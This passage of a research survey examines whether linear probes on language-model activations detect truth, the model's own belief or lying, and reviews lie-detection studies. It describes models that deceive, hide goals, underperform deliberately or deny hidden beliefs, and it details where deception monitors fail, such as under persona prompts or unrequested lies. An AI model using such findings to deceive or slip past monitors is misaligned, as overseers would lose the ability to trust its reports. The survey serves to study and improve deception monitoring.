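W_self compares endorsed with rejected answers of the same correctness, and W_correct compares correct with wrong answers that have the same self-judgement. Both weight the four groups equally, however many answers each contains. The usual contrast, μ_A − μ_D, compares correct answers that the model endorses with wrong ones that it rejects. It equals the sum of W_self and W_correct, so it mixes correctness with self-judgement.

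Lu also computed an ordinary difference-of-means direction from the correctness labels alone. The table shows what happened on conflict cases when Lu fitted each direction on one set of questions and tested it on the other. The figures are AUROCs averaged over the middle and later layers:

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness labels only, ranking C above B | W_self, predicting self-judgement | W_correct, predicting correctness |
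|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
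| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

W_correct, the direction fitted only to correctness labels, ranked wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected in all eight transfers. W_self predicted self-judgement every time. As in Jayabahu's game, the AUROCs for correctness and self-judgement add up to 1 on conflict cases, so 0.167 for correctness means 0.833 for self-judgement.

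The results were similar within a single set of questions. On held-out questions, W_self predicted self-judgement in all eight combinations of model and question set, with AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.915. W_correct predicted correctness only for Llama on maths (0.693), and its other seven scores ranged from 0.219 to 0.483.

A strong correlation between the training labels cannot explain the reversal. Correctness and self-judgement agreed for only 55% to 75% of answers in Lu's samples, compared with 90% agreement between truth and plausibility in the 1,000 statements. Agreement was lowest for OLMo on maths, at 55%, yet the correctness-only direction from those answers produced the strongest reversal in the table, 0.874.

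With 55% agreement, difference of means gives the confound only about a tenth of its full weight. If the two concepts had perpendicular directions that stayed the same across both sets of questions, such a reversal would require self-judgement to be about three times as strong in the activations as correctness. Alternatively, their directions may overlap.

### Controls for likelihood and length

A model may endorse an answer because it was a likely thing to write, so Lu checked whether likelihood could explain the results. On the film questions, the right answers that the model rejected tended to have a higher average log-probability than the wrong ones it endorsed, in all four models (AUROCs from 0.546 to 0.692). W_self still ranked the endorsed answers higher. On the maths questions, likelihood did favour the endorsed answers, so it could explain part of the result there.

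Lu therefore residualised the scores on average log-probability and answer length. Before this step, the AUROC of W_self for self-judgement exceeded that of W_correct for correctness by 0.138 to 0.761 across transfers. Afterwards, the gap ranged from 0.180 to 0.751. In OLMo's transfer from films to maths, it fell from 0.334 to 0.180, so likelihood and length probably contributed to the gap in that case.

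Matching the conflict cases by the combined length of question and answer also left a positive gap in every transfer, with a minimum of 0.198. The gap persisted when Lu fitted the directions only to differences between two answers to the same question, so the results did not depend on some questions being easier than others.

Lu tested the same directions on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, without fitting anything to those datasets. W_self had an AUROC above 0.5 for self-judgement in all 16 tests (0.544 to 0.823), and W_correct was below 0.5 for correctness in all 16 (0.206 to 0.487). These tests are less natural because Lu inserted each answer letter instead of letting the model choose one. All 16 gaps stayed positive when Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y and swapped their meanings, although four were too imprecise to exclude zero.

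### Does the correctness direction contain any correctness?

It would be easy to conclude from the AUROCs below 0.5 that the activations contain nothing about correctness beyond self-judgement, but that doesn't follow. Within one set of questions, the difference between the average activations in B and C is exactly W_correct − W_self. Scoring both groups along W_correct therefore separates their averages by

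‖W_correct‖² − W_correct · W_self

This is negative whenever the component of W_self along W_correct is longer than W_correct. For example, if W_self is twice as long as W_correct and the angle between them is 45 degrees, that component is 1.41 times as long as W_correct and the ranking reverses. But the activations still contain a correctness signal at right angles to W_self, and a probe along that direction would rank B above C on average.

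Lu's regressions suggest that the transferred W_correct direction still carries some information about correctness, though its score depends more on self-judgement. Lu used all four kinds of answer, compared only answers to the same question, and estimated how the score depends on correctness and self-judgement separately. Going from a wrong answer to a right one raised the score by about 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations, while going from a rejected answer to an endorsed one raised it by about 0.7 to 1.4.

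The overlap may come partly from how Lu measured self-judgement. Dividing answers into endorsed and rejected hides differences of degree. A model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 for its right answers and 0.75 for its wrong ones, and both would count as endorsed. The comparison of A with C would then still partly reflect self-judgement, just as mislabelled plausibility left part of the confound in conditional probing. Using the exact probability as the baseline and measuring what the activations add to it would test this. Lu studied only differences between average activations and did not test nonlinear probes or probes fitted to each task.

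The sample also limits the conclusion. Lu kept questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and answers about which it gave a confident verdict. For OLMo on maths, this left 362 of 5,549 questions. The maths set already excluded every question that a smaller model solved in all eight attempts. These choices produce the many conflict cases that the test requires, but the resulting sample can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur in ordinary use. On easy questions, where a model is usually right and endorses its answer, a probe that follows self-judgement would also predict correctness well.

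### Does success on true and false statements identify belief?

Some researchers want truth probes to reveal what a model takes to be true, even when it writes something else. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that a probe's accuracy on labelled statements cannot show that it does this. A probe learns to predict the labels, and people can label only statements whose truth is settled. For these statements, truth coincides with many other properties, including "true and easy to verify online", "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that detected any of these properties would score about as well as one that detected truth.

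Conflict cases can rule out some of these alternatives but not all. Popular misconceptions help distinguish truth from common opinion, because experts can still label them, but not truth from expert opinion, which supplies the labels. Label errors add to the problem, because a probe for common opinion will match the labels better than a truth probe wherever they repeat a popular mistake. Levinstein and Herrmann found one such mistake, "Humans have five senses", in a dataset of scientific facts.

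They also showed the problem in practice, with neural-network probes of a type that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had introduced earlier in 2023. They trained these on three late layers of LLaMA-30B, using statements about topics such as animals and cities. The ranges cover the three layers:

| Training data | Facts | Negated facts | Companies | Negated companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative statements on other topics | 81–83% | 37–41% | 72–77% | 43–56% |
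| All affirmative statements, plus negations from the other dataset | – | 53–60% | – | 57–63% |

A probe that gets 82% of the affirmative facts right would get roughly 18% of the negated ones right if it ignored "not" completely. The probes did better than that but worse than chance. Even after training on the affirmative version of every test statement and on 550 negated statements about companies, they were only slightly better than chance on negated facts.

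Two later results weaken the empirical part of the argument. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements transferred well in larger models. They used simpler sentences and earlier layers, such as layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

Haller and colleagues found that negation did not lower the AUROC of a neural-network probe trained on negated statements. They conclude that the earlier failure came from the trained probe, not the model's representation. The result shows that a probe can read truth from negated statements, but not that the same direction works for both affirmative and negated ones.

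### Coherence, uniformity and use

If labels are the problem, one response is to train without them, on the pairs of affirmed and denied statements described earlier. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. The second is small if either output is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time.

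A probe can reach zero loss without detecting truth by giving 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one. Levinstein and Herrmann found almost exactly this pattern at the last layer of LLaMA-30B, where the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and accuracy was 55%. This happened even though they had followed the original method in subtracting each group's average and rescaling, which should have hidden the difference between the two groups.

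They argue that coherence could not identify truth even if training avoided this failure, because other properties are coherent too. For any property P, the probabilities that a sentence is "true and P" and that it is not "true and P" add up to 1. But a probe must meet a stronger condition, because it scores the negated sentence and not the negation of the whole property. For example, a probe for "true and commonly believed" should reject both "Humans have exactly five senses", which is false, and its denial, which few people believe. Its outputs would add up to 0 instead of 1, so it would fail a consistency test.

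A probe that tracks what most people believe passes that test but can fail on combined statements. If 60% of people believe one claim and 60% believe another, as few as 20% may believe both, so the probe could accept each claim but reject the statement that both are true. Coherence tests can therefore rule out some alternatives to truth if they include misconceptions and combinations of disputed claims, but they cannot rule out that a probe tracks the opinions of one consistent expert.

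Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, respond by combining four criteria, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy.** The probe is usually right about things the model should know.
- **Coherence.** Its outputs are consistent across rephrasings, negations and combinations of statements.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activations works for every subject.
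- **Use.** The model relies on the representation when it produces text.

Under the uniformity criterion, a direction does not count as a single representation of truth if it points one way for "larger than" and the opposite way for "smaller than". Lu's W_self meets this criterion better than W_correct does, because it keeps the same meaning across arithmetic and film casts. Uniformity alone therefore favours W_self, even though W_self is wrong about many of the conflict cases.

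An analogy from Levinstein and Herrmann shows why use is on the list. Suppose your uncle always predicts share prices wrongly, and you make good forecasts by reversing whatever he says. Your forecasts rely only on information from him, but they are not his beliefs, and he invests according to his own. A probe can likewise turn a model's activations into accurate judgements that the model never makes.

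Some researchers avoid activations and infer beliefs from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, estimated a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and found that it predicted responses to new prompts better in more capable models. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) reports that larger models also answer related questions more consistently. Both results support attributing beliefs to capable models, though they don't show that a particular probe detects those beliefs. Beliefs inferred from behaviour can still serve as labels for testing a probe, and these labels don't depend on whether the statements are true.

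### Is self-judgement a confound or the target?

Which of these a probe should track depends on what it is for. A probe meant to catch factual errors should track correctness, and the model's own judgement is a serious confound because confident mistakes are the errors the model is most likely to miss. For lie detection, objective truth is the confound. A lie contradicts what the speaker takes to be true, so a lie detector should not flag an honest mistake, and a probe that follows the model's own judgement is closer to what is needed.

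But a model's view of an answer may differ from what it says about that answer when asked. These are the possibilities for a model that has to calculate 14 × 14 (which is 196):

| Case | Correct? | Does the model take it to be correct? | Says "Yes" when asked? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 196 honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers 197 by mistake | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers 197 to mislead, then admits it | No | No | No | Yes |
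| Answers 197 to mislead and stands by it | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A correctness probe raises a false alarm in the second case. A probe that predicts the model's later "Yes" or "No" avoids this false alarm but misses the lie in the fourth case, which is the most important one for a monitor to catch.

Lu's experiment cannot show which of the two W_self follows, because nothing in it gave the models a reason to lie. Lu notes that the "Yes" or "No" may reflect familiarity, fluency or a general policy about how to respond, as well as an assessment of the answer. Llama-3.1-8B may have had such a policy, since it rejected 78% of the film answers in the final sample, including two-thirds of the correct ones. A general tendency to answer "No" when asked about actors' names would produce this pattern even if the model did not believe the particular answers were wrong.

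Researchers could separate belief from stated self-judgement using models that hold a known belief but deny it when questioned. Cooney (2026) built 13 models with hidden beliefs in *Did you lie?* and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

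## What do lie-detection probes detect?

Most research on lie detection in language models counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the speaker believes. By this definition, someone who thinks a shop is closed but tells a friend it is open has lied, even if the shop turns out to be open. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it excludes misleading statements that the speaker believes.

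To apply it, researchers have to know what the model believes, and role-play makes this hard to establish. After the prompt "You are a staunch flat-earther", a model will deny that the Earth is round. This is a lie only if the model still believes what it would say as an ordinary assistant, and Cooney warns that some role-play prompts may change that belief.

### Whose belief counts?

One solution is to choose a fixed reference point. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) use the model's default belief, the answer it consistently gives as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. A reply that contradicts this answer counts as a lie, even if it suits the character the model is playing. They define lies this way because users read the same false claim whatever caused the model to write it.

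They sampled five answers to each question under a plain assistant prompt to establish the model's default beliefs, then discarded questions on which the model disagreed with the facts. Default belief and truth therefore always agree in their data. Without honest mistakes to distinguish the two, a probe that detects truth would score as well as one that detects belief.

*Telling FIBS* accepts three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The fact may appear clearly in the conversation, as when a tool returns a result that the model then misreports. The model may give a different answer once researchers remove the pressure to lie. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training.

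*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether role-play changes a model's beliefs. It uses false claims that historical figures would have accepted, and scales a truth probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones 1. Training Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in character raised the score of these claims by only 0.05, and when challenged, the model defended them 14% of the time. A deeper form of character training raised the score by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time.

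The largest shift came from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly. It raised the scores of false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28. Prompts and light training therefore seem to mainly change what a model outputs, while some kinds of training may also change what it represents as true. But part of this evidence comes from a truth probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

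### Confounds in the training data

Every lie-detection probe needs examples of honest and dishonest replies, and the usual ways of producing them make the two groups differ in other respects too:

| Training data | What else separates honest replies from lies |
|---|---|
| True and false statements in reply to "Please state a fact" | Whether the reply does what the user asked |
| The same statements after an honest or a dishonest instruction | The instruction |
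| Stories in which a character has a reason to be truthful or to deceive | The character's incentive |
| Instructed answers followed by "Did you lie?" | The instruction and, in part, the word "Yes" |
| Answers that repeat or contradict facts in the prompt | Agreement with the prompt |
| A single question answered "Yes" and "No" | Everything that differs between the two words |

A well-known probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, uses the second recipe. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, and the researchers then insert the same factual statement as its reply. They leave out the last five tokens, so the probe's training data might cover only "The blue whale is the". Because the statement is the same in both groups, the probe can't use its truth to tell them apart. The aim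 is to isolate an intention to deceive, but a probe that detected only the deceptive instruction would fit the labels equally well.

Cooney instructs a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. After the model answers a question about a city, Cooney asks a follow-up question about whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at its "Yes" or "No". Because the model denies some of its lies, the probe can't rely on that word alone. But every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie.

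The fifth recipe comes from DolusChat, a dataset that pairs a truthful and a dishonest answer to the same prompt. A probe therefore can't predict the label from the prompt alone, but it may learn to detect answers that contradict the prompt instead of lies in general.

### High scores on realistic deception

Despite these confounds, some probes work well outside their training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. Its training data contained only simple facts, and the model in the insider-trading scenario deceived without being told to. The probe must therefore have detected more than the wording of its training prompts.

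The detection rate at a fixed threshold is less certain. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe flagged at least 96% of deceptive replies and 1% of honest ones. Cooney could reproduce this on a role-play dataset only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. When Cooney set the threshold as the original paper describes, the probe flagged 73.2% of deceptive replies.

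Cooney also tested this type of probe on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that induced lies for many reasons. Its median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies and the share of honest replies that it classifies correctly, was 0.84. Accuracy tended to be higher for more capable models. Such a detector could help auditors even if it detects something that correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour, because they would combine it with other evidence.

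### Flat-earthers, wizards and phrenologists

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts. They wrote prompts for 15 such characters, five from real life (such as an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a Party member in Orwell's *1984*) and five from history (such as a phrenologist). Each prompt describes the character but does not tell the model what to answer.

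Three models, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once truthfully as an assistant and once falsely in character. This produced 8,916 replies. A language model filtered them, and one of the researchers then checked that each reply matched its label.

In the first test, each reply follows the prompt that produced it, so all false replies come after a persona prompt and all true ones after the assistant prompt. A probe could therefore score perfectly by recognising the prompt. In the second test, both replies follow the persona prompt. For example, a conspiracy theorist might say either that the Moon landing was real or that the government filmed it in Hollywood, and the probe has to rank the true reply higher.

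The shared prompt introduces conflicts of its own. The true reply is now less likely than the false one, contradicts the character's beliefs and fails to comply with the instruction to play that character. To examine these confounds one at a time, the researchers built three further test sets:

- **Likelihood.** A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and the model has already given many of them. The next wrong answer is more likely than the right one in every example.
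- **Persona belief.** The model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt leaves open whether her reply should agree with that belief.
- **Instruction compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the right answer appears as "(13)" and breaks the rule, while the wrong one appears as "[11]" and follows it.

The table gives AUROCs for ranking true replies above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. The first two rows are versions of one probe, and the last is a new probe that the researchers designed:

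| Training data | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions (original version) | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
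| Role-play stories (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

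When the prompt gives the label away, most of the earlier probes have AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. Under a shared prompt, two of them fall below chance, to 0.438 and 0.328. The ranking is reversed, as in Jayabahu's game, so the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC of 0.328 becomes 0.672 when the target is the character's false reply.

Inserting text that the model did not write does not by itself explain the drop. When the researchers instead placed both replies after the assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991. In that test, the false reply was the inserted one, but the true reply was again the more likely and more compliant of the two.

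### Is compliance the explanation?

All but one of the earlier probes score below chance on the compliance test. The exception, "Are you being deceptive?", scores 0.956, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because it ranks replies backwards on two of the other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest makes their activations when they lie resemble their activations when they break a rule. If so, a probe trained on lies would also respond to a broken formatting rule.

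A probe that scores near zero on this test may still respond to truth, but less strongly than it responds to format. Sensitivity to format does not predict which probes work well on role-play. For example, the DolusChat probe has the lowest compliance score in the table (0.032) but the highest shared-prompt score of any earlier probe (0.901). The model may represent obeying a formatting rule and staying in character as different concepts, so low compliance scores are at most part of the explanation.

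On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scores at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests and 1.000 when each reply follows its own prompt, but only 0.171 when the replies share a prompt. Since none of the three confounds was enough by itself to make the probe fail, the researchers conclude that it probably responds to other confounds they have not identified.

The known confounds might also mislead a probe only when they occur together. Suppose a probe's score gives 1 point for truth and 0.4 points each for likelihood, persona belief and compliance. If one of these three favours the false reply and the other two favour neither, the true reply scores higher, 1 to 0.4. Under a shared prompt, all three can favour the false reply, which then scores higher, 1.2 to 1. Testing each confound separately would miss this failure.

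### Forced-opposite training

The new probe's training data also includes conflict cases. In one, a prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers insert "Yes" as one reply and "No" as the other, labelling "Yes" as honest and "No" as a lie. The model assigns more than 99% of the probability to "No", so the true answer is both unlikely and contrary to the instruction.

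These forced-opposite questions make up a third of the training data by weight. The rest are ordinary true and false statements, half of them negated. Compliance therefore still agrees with truth more often than it conflicts, but a probe can no longer classify every example correctly by compliance alone.

The researchers also changed which token the probe reads and how they present the statements. They added these changes one by one:

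| Version | Own prompts | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, read at their last token | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Read at the marker that ends the turn | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Statements presented as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Forced-opposite questions added | 0.981 | 0.975 | 1.000 |

Most of the gain on the persona tests comes from reading a different token. Almost all of the gain on the compliance test comes from the forced-opposite questions, which also give a smaller but useful gain on the persona tests. The probe in the last row uses only statements about cities and Spanish words. The full probe, which also covers chemical elements, scores 0.980 and 0.976 on the persona tests.

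Its perfect confounder scores are expected, because the training data contain the same kind of conflict as the test sets. The persona results are better evidence, since the training data contain no personas. They are also reasonably good on other models, with AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.900 on Gemma 3 and 0.964 and 0.988 on Gemma 4.

The new probe scores lowest on fictional characters, however. For the Harry Potter wizard on Gemma 3, it scores only 0.693 under a shared prompt. The researchers suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds mix with facts about the real one. The DolusChat probe also scores higher than the new probe on Gemma 3 under a shared prompt (0.934 against 0.900).

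### Sarcasm and recital

Some false statements deceive nobody. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the two Goldowsky-Dill probes for Llama 3.3 70B on harmless replies that resemble deception. In one test, the model completes facts sarcastically. In another, it plays "Wrong Answers Only". In a third, an actor rehearses the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". The researchers labelled every reply as honest, so every alarm counts as a false one:

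| Reply | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Sarcasm, "Wrong Answers Only", counterfactuals, recital | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | 96% (role-play probe), 4% (instruction probe) |
| Alien visitor, paraphrase, translation | Below 36% |

The paraphrased and translated lines come from the same collection of deceptive replies as the recited ones, but the probes flag them far less often. A deceptive line is therefore not enough to trigger the probes reliably, and the framing of the task probably matters. The low rate for the alien is harder to interpret, because some of its replies may have been true. In Gupta and colleagues' example, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

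Whether the other results are errors depends on the definition of a lie. A sarcastic falsehood contradicts the model's default belief, so a detector of such contradictions should flag it. Flagging it is a false alarm only if lying requires an intention to deceive, or at least a sincere assertion. An actor's line does not assert anything, so flagging it is harder to defend. The distinction also matters for monitoring, because users who request fiction, jokes or rehearsals would trigger many alarms.

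Probes can also flag truthful replies. Natarajan and colleagues describe a model acting as a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation. Their probe, which used the default instructions from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The compliance test would predict this pattern.

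### Lies that nobody asked for

Most training examples contain an instruction to lie, but a monitor would mainly need to catch models that deceive without one. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two cases in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. All prompts contained a fact and a question about it. Some also told the model to answer honestly or deceptively. Others gave it only an incentive to deceive, and a second language model judged whether it did. Luikham counted both false statements and omissions as deception, although an omission is not a lie under the definition above.

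| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

Each probe also works on the other kind of deception, so the two kinds clearly have something in common. The directions for spontaneous and instructed fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.52, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. But the transfer is uneven, and the difference is much larger when a probe must also classify the type of deception. After training on instructed examples, such a probe identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. After training on spontaneous examples, it identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions.

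Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so probes trained on it have to be more sensitive. Another possible explanation is the confound in the instructed data, where the instruction determines the label and a probe can succeed by recognising the instruction. In the spontaneous data, an incentive is present whether or not the model deceives, so recognising the incentive isn't enough. A probe trained on spontaneous cases has an AUROC of only 0.604 just before the reply begins, which suggests that the useful signal appears as the model writes.

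The models with hidden beliefs that Cooney trained are a harder test. Median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 for the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the "Did you lie?" probe. Cooney also gave a model without this training a prompt describing one of the hidden behaviours, knowing the user's gender but denying it. The first probe did no better than chance here either (0.50), so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The second reached 0.85, so the training probably caused its drop.

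### One kind of deception or several?

The instruction in the training prompt strongly affects what a probe detects. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of prompt, factual statements, token choice and layer. The prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' scores, compared with 2.5% for the choice of statements. They conclude that these probes detect the intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the prompt is the only thing that differs between the two groups of training examples, so a probe that merely recognised the instruction would be just as sensitive to its wording.

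They then compared probes on ten deception datasets. With the default instructions, AUROCs ranged from 0.374 on one part of MASK, where prompts pressure models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, to 0.984 on a game that openly calls for lying. Replacing those instructions with the best single alternative raised the average AUROC only from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the probes using the test results.

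A fairer test used artificial datasets for 16 known types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The probe trained for a given type beat the default on 12 of them but ranked among the top three on only eight, so the types overlap considerably. A probe trained on examples from the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten original datasets. The activations contain information that separates honest from deceptive replies, but a direction found in one setting often fails to detect it in another, and some of this information may be specific to the dataset.

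*Telling FIBS* addresses this with larger probes and more varied training data, totaling 163,016 conversations. Many use a factorial design, in which the model first answers truthfully or falsely, then replies "Yes" or "No" to a question such as "Did you answer accurately?". "Yes" is honest after a true answer and a lie after a false one. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the first answer nor the final word alone predicts whether the final reply is a lie, so a probe has to combine them.

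In one set of tests, AI agents had secret instructions to complete a second task. A probe that only detected these instructions would also flag the steps before the agent started that task, but those steps count as honest. The best probes still had AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks.

The same work includes a good conflict case for belief. Two models give the same denial of a hidden goal that only one of them has, so identical text is a lie from one model and honest from the other. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995. This rules out wording, length and topic as explanations, but the two models also differ in their weights. A second test removes that difference by comparing a model's real hidden goal with other goals, and AUROCs reached 0.997. These results are much more encouraging than Cooney's, but most of the training data are artificial, and only 5.5% of the conversations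 contain written reasoning.

### What this means for monitoring

A confounded detector makes predictable errors, which depend on the concept it follows:

| Concept it follows | Lies it misses | Honest replies it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Falsehoods that an instruction or role calls for | Truthful replies that break an instruction |
| Likelihood | Falsehoods that the context makes likely | Truths that the context makes unlikely |
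| An instruction to deceive | Lies that nobody asked for | Fiction, rehearsals and games |
| Truth instead of belief | True statements that the model thinks are false | Honest mistakes |

Most of a lie detector's alarms can be false when lies are rare. Suppose a model writes a million honest replies and 100 lies. A detector that catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest replies raises about 10,073 alarms, of which only 73 are real. If it also flags most fiction and sarcasm, the share of real alarms is even lower.

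The missed lies matter more if developers also use the detector in training. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied a scheme in which careful reviewers check the replies that a probe flags and a less careful reviewer handles the rest. The less careful reviewer prefers an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. But if the detector consistently missed obedient lies, this scheme would reward those lies in particular.

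Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that false alarms could rise to impractical levels when the detector's training data differed from the replies it had to judge. The threshold can also miss lies. On Cooney's models with hidden beliefs, the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe ranked lies above honest replies fairly often (AUROC 0.75), but with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary replies, its balanced accuracy was close to chance.

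Before relying on a detector, developers should therefore run at least these tests:

1. Place true and false replies after the same prompt, including prompts that favour the false one.
2. Set truth against likelihood, persona belief and compliance, first separately and then together.
3. Measure false alarms on fiction, sarcasm, recital and honest mistakes.
4. Include lies that no prompt requested, from models whose beliefs the developers have verified in some other way.
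5. Fix the threshold on ordinary replies from the intended setting, then report both missed lies and false alarms on new ones.

The fourth test is the hardest to build because, as Cooney points out, proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test can include only lies that researchers already have some way to expose, so a detector that passes may still miss others.

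## Does a probe that separates two concepts show which one the model uses?

A probe can separate truth from plausibility perfectly without showing which one affects the model's output. Suppose the activations have two components, truth t and plausibility n, each +1 or −1, and the rest of the model answers "True" whenever n is positive. A probe trained on a balanced factorial dataset finds t and classifies every statement correctly, but the model's answers don't depend on t.

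In this example, the model's answers to the conflict cases would reveal the problem, because they would follow plausibility. The answers are less informative when they follow truth, since the model may get truth from a different part of its activations than the one the probe reads.

### Do higher probe scores go with better grammar?

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with higher syntax-probe scores make fewer grammatical mistakes, as one might expect if the probes read information that models use. They trained structural probes and two other kinds of syntax probe on each of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They measured grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has one acceptable sentence, and the model succeeds if it gives that sentence the higher probability.

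None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy across models. The correlation was about 0.28 for structural probes (p = 0.12) and almost zero for a probe that predicts each word's head. The results were similar within models. On four difficult sets of sentences, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe found the link that mattered most, such as the one between subject and verb. For most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of the sentences in three of these sets. Two unrelated tests that each succeed half the time would match on 50%.

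A positive correlation would have been hard to interpret anyway, because a model with generally better activations may do well on both measures. The researchers therefore trained a control probe to predict the distances between fixed word vectors that ignore context. This probe compared only words with the same part of speech, so syntax helped little with the predictions. The researchers then entered the scores from both probes into one regression.

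Anaphor agreement (choosing "herself" over "himself" after "Mary") was the only one of 13 grammatical phenomena for which any syntax probe was a significant predictor, so the control mattered most there. The relationship remained after the control, but the researchers still suspect a coincidence because the control probe itself predicted accuracy on irregular word forms for no obvious reason.

A probe score is therefore a poor substitute for testing a model's grammar. But the study does not show that models make no use of the syntax that probes find. With only 32 models, many from the same families, it could easily have missed a modest correlation, and some models may use syntax in a form that linear probes detect poorly. The study also included no interventions.

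### Changing a concept and watching the output

An intervention tests use more directly:

1. Run the model on a text up to a chosen layer.
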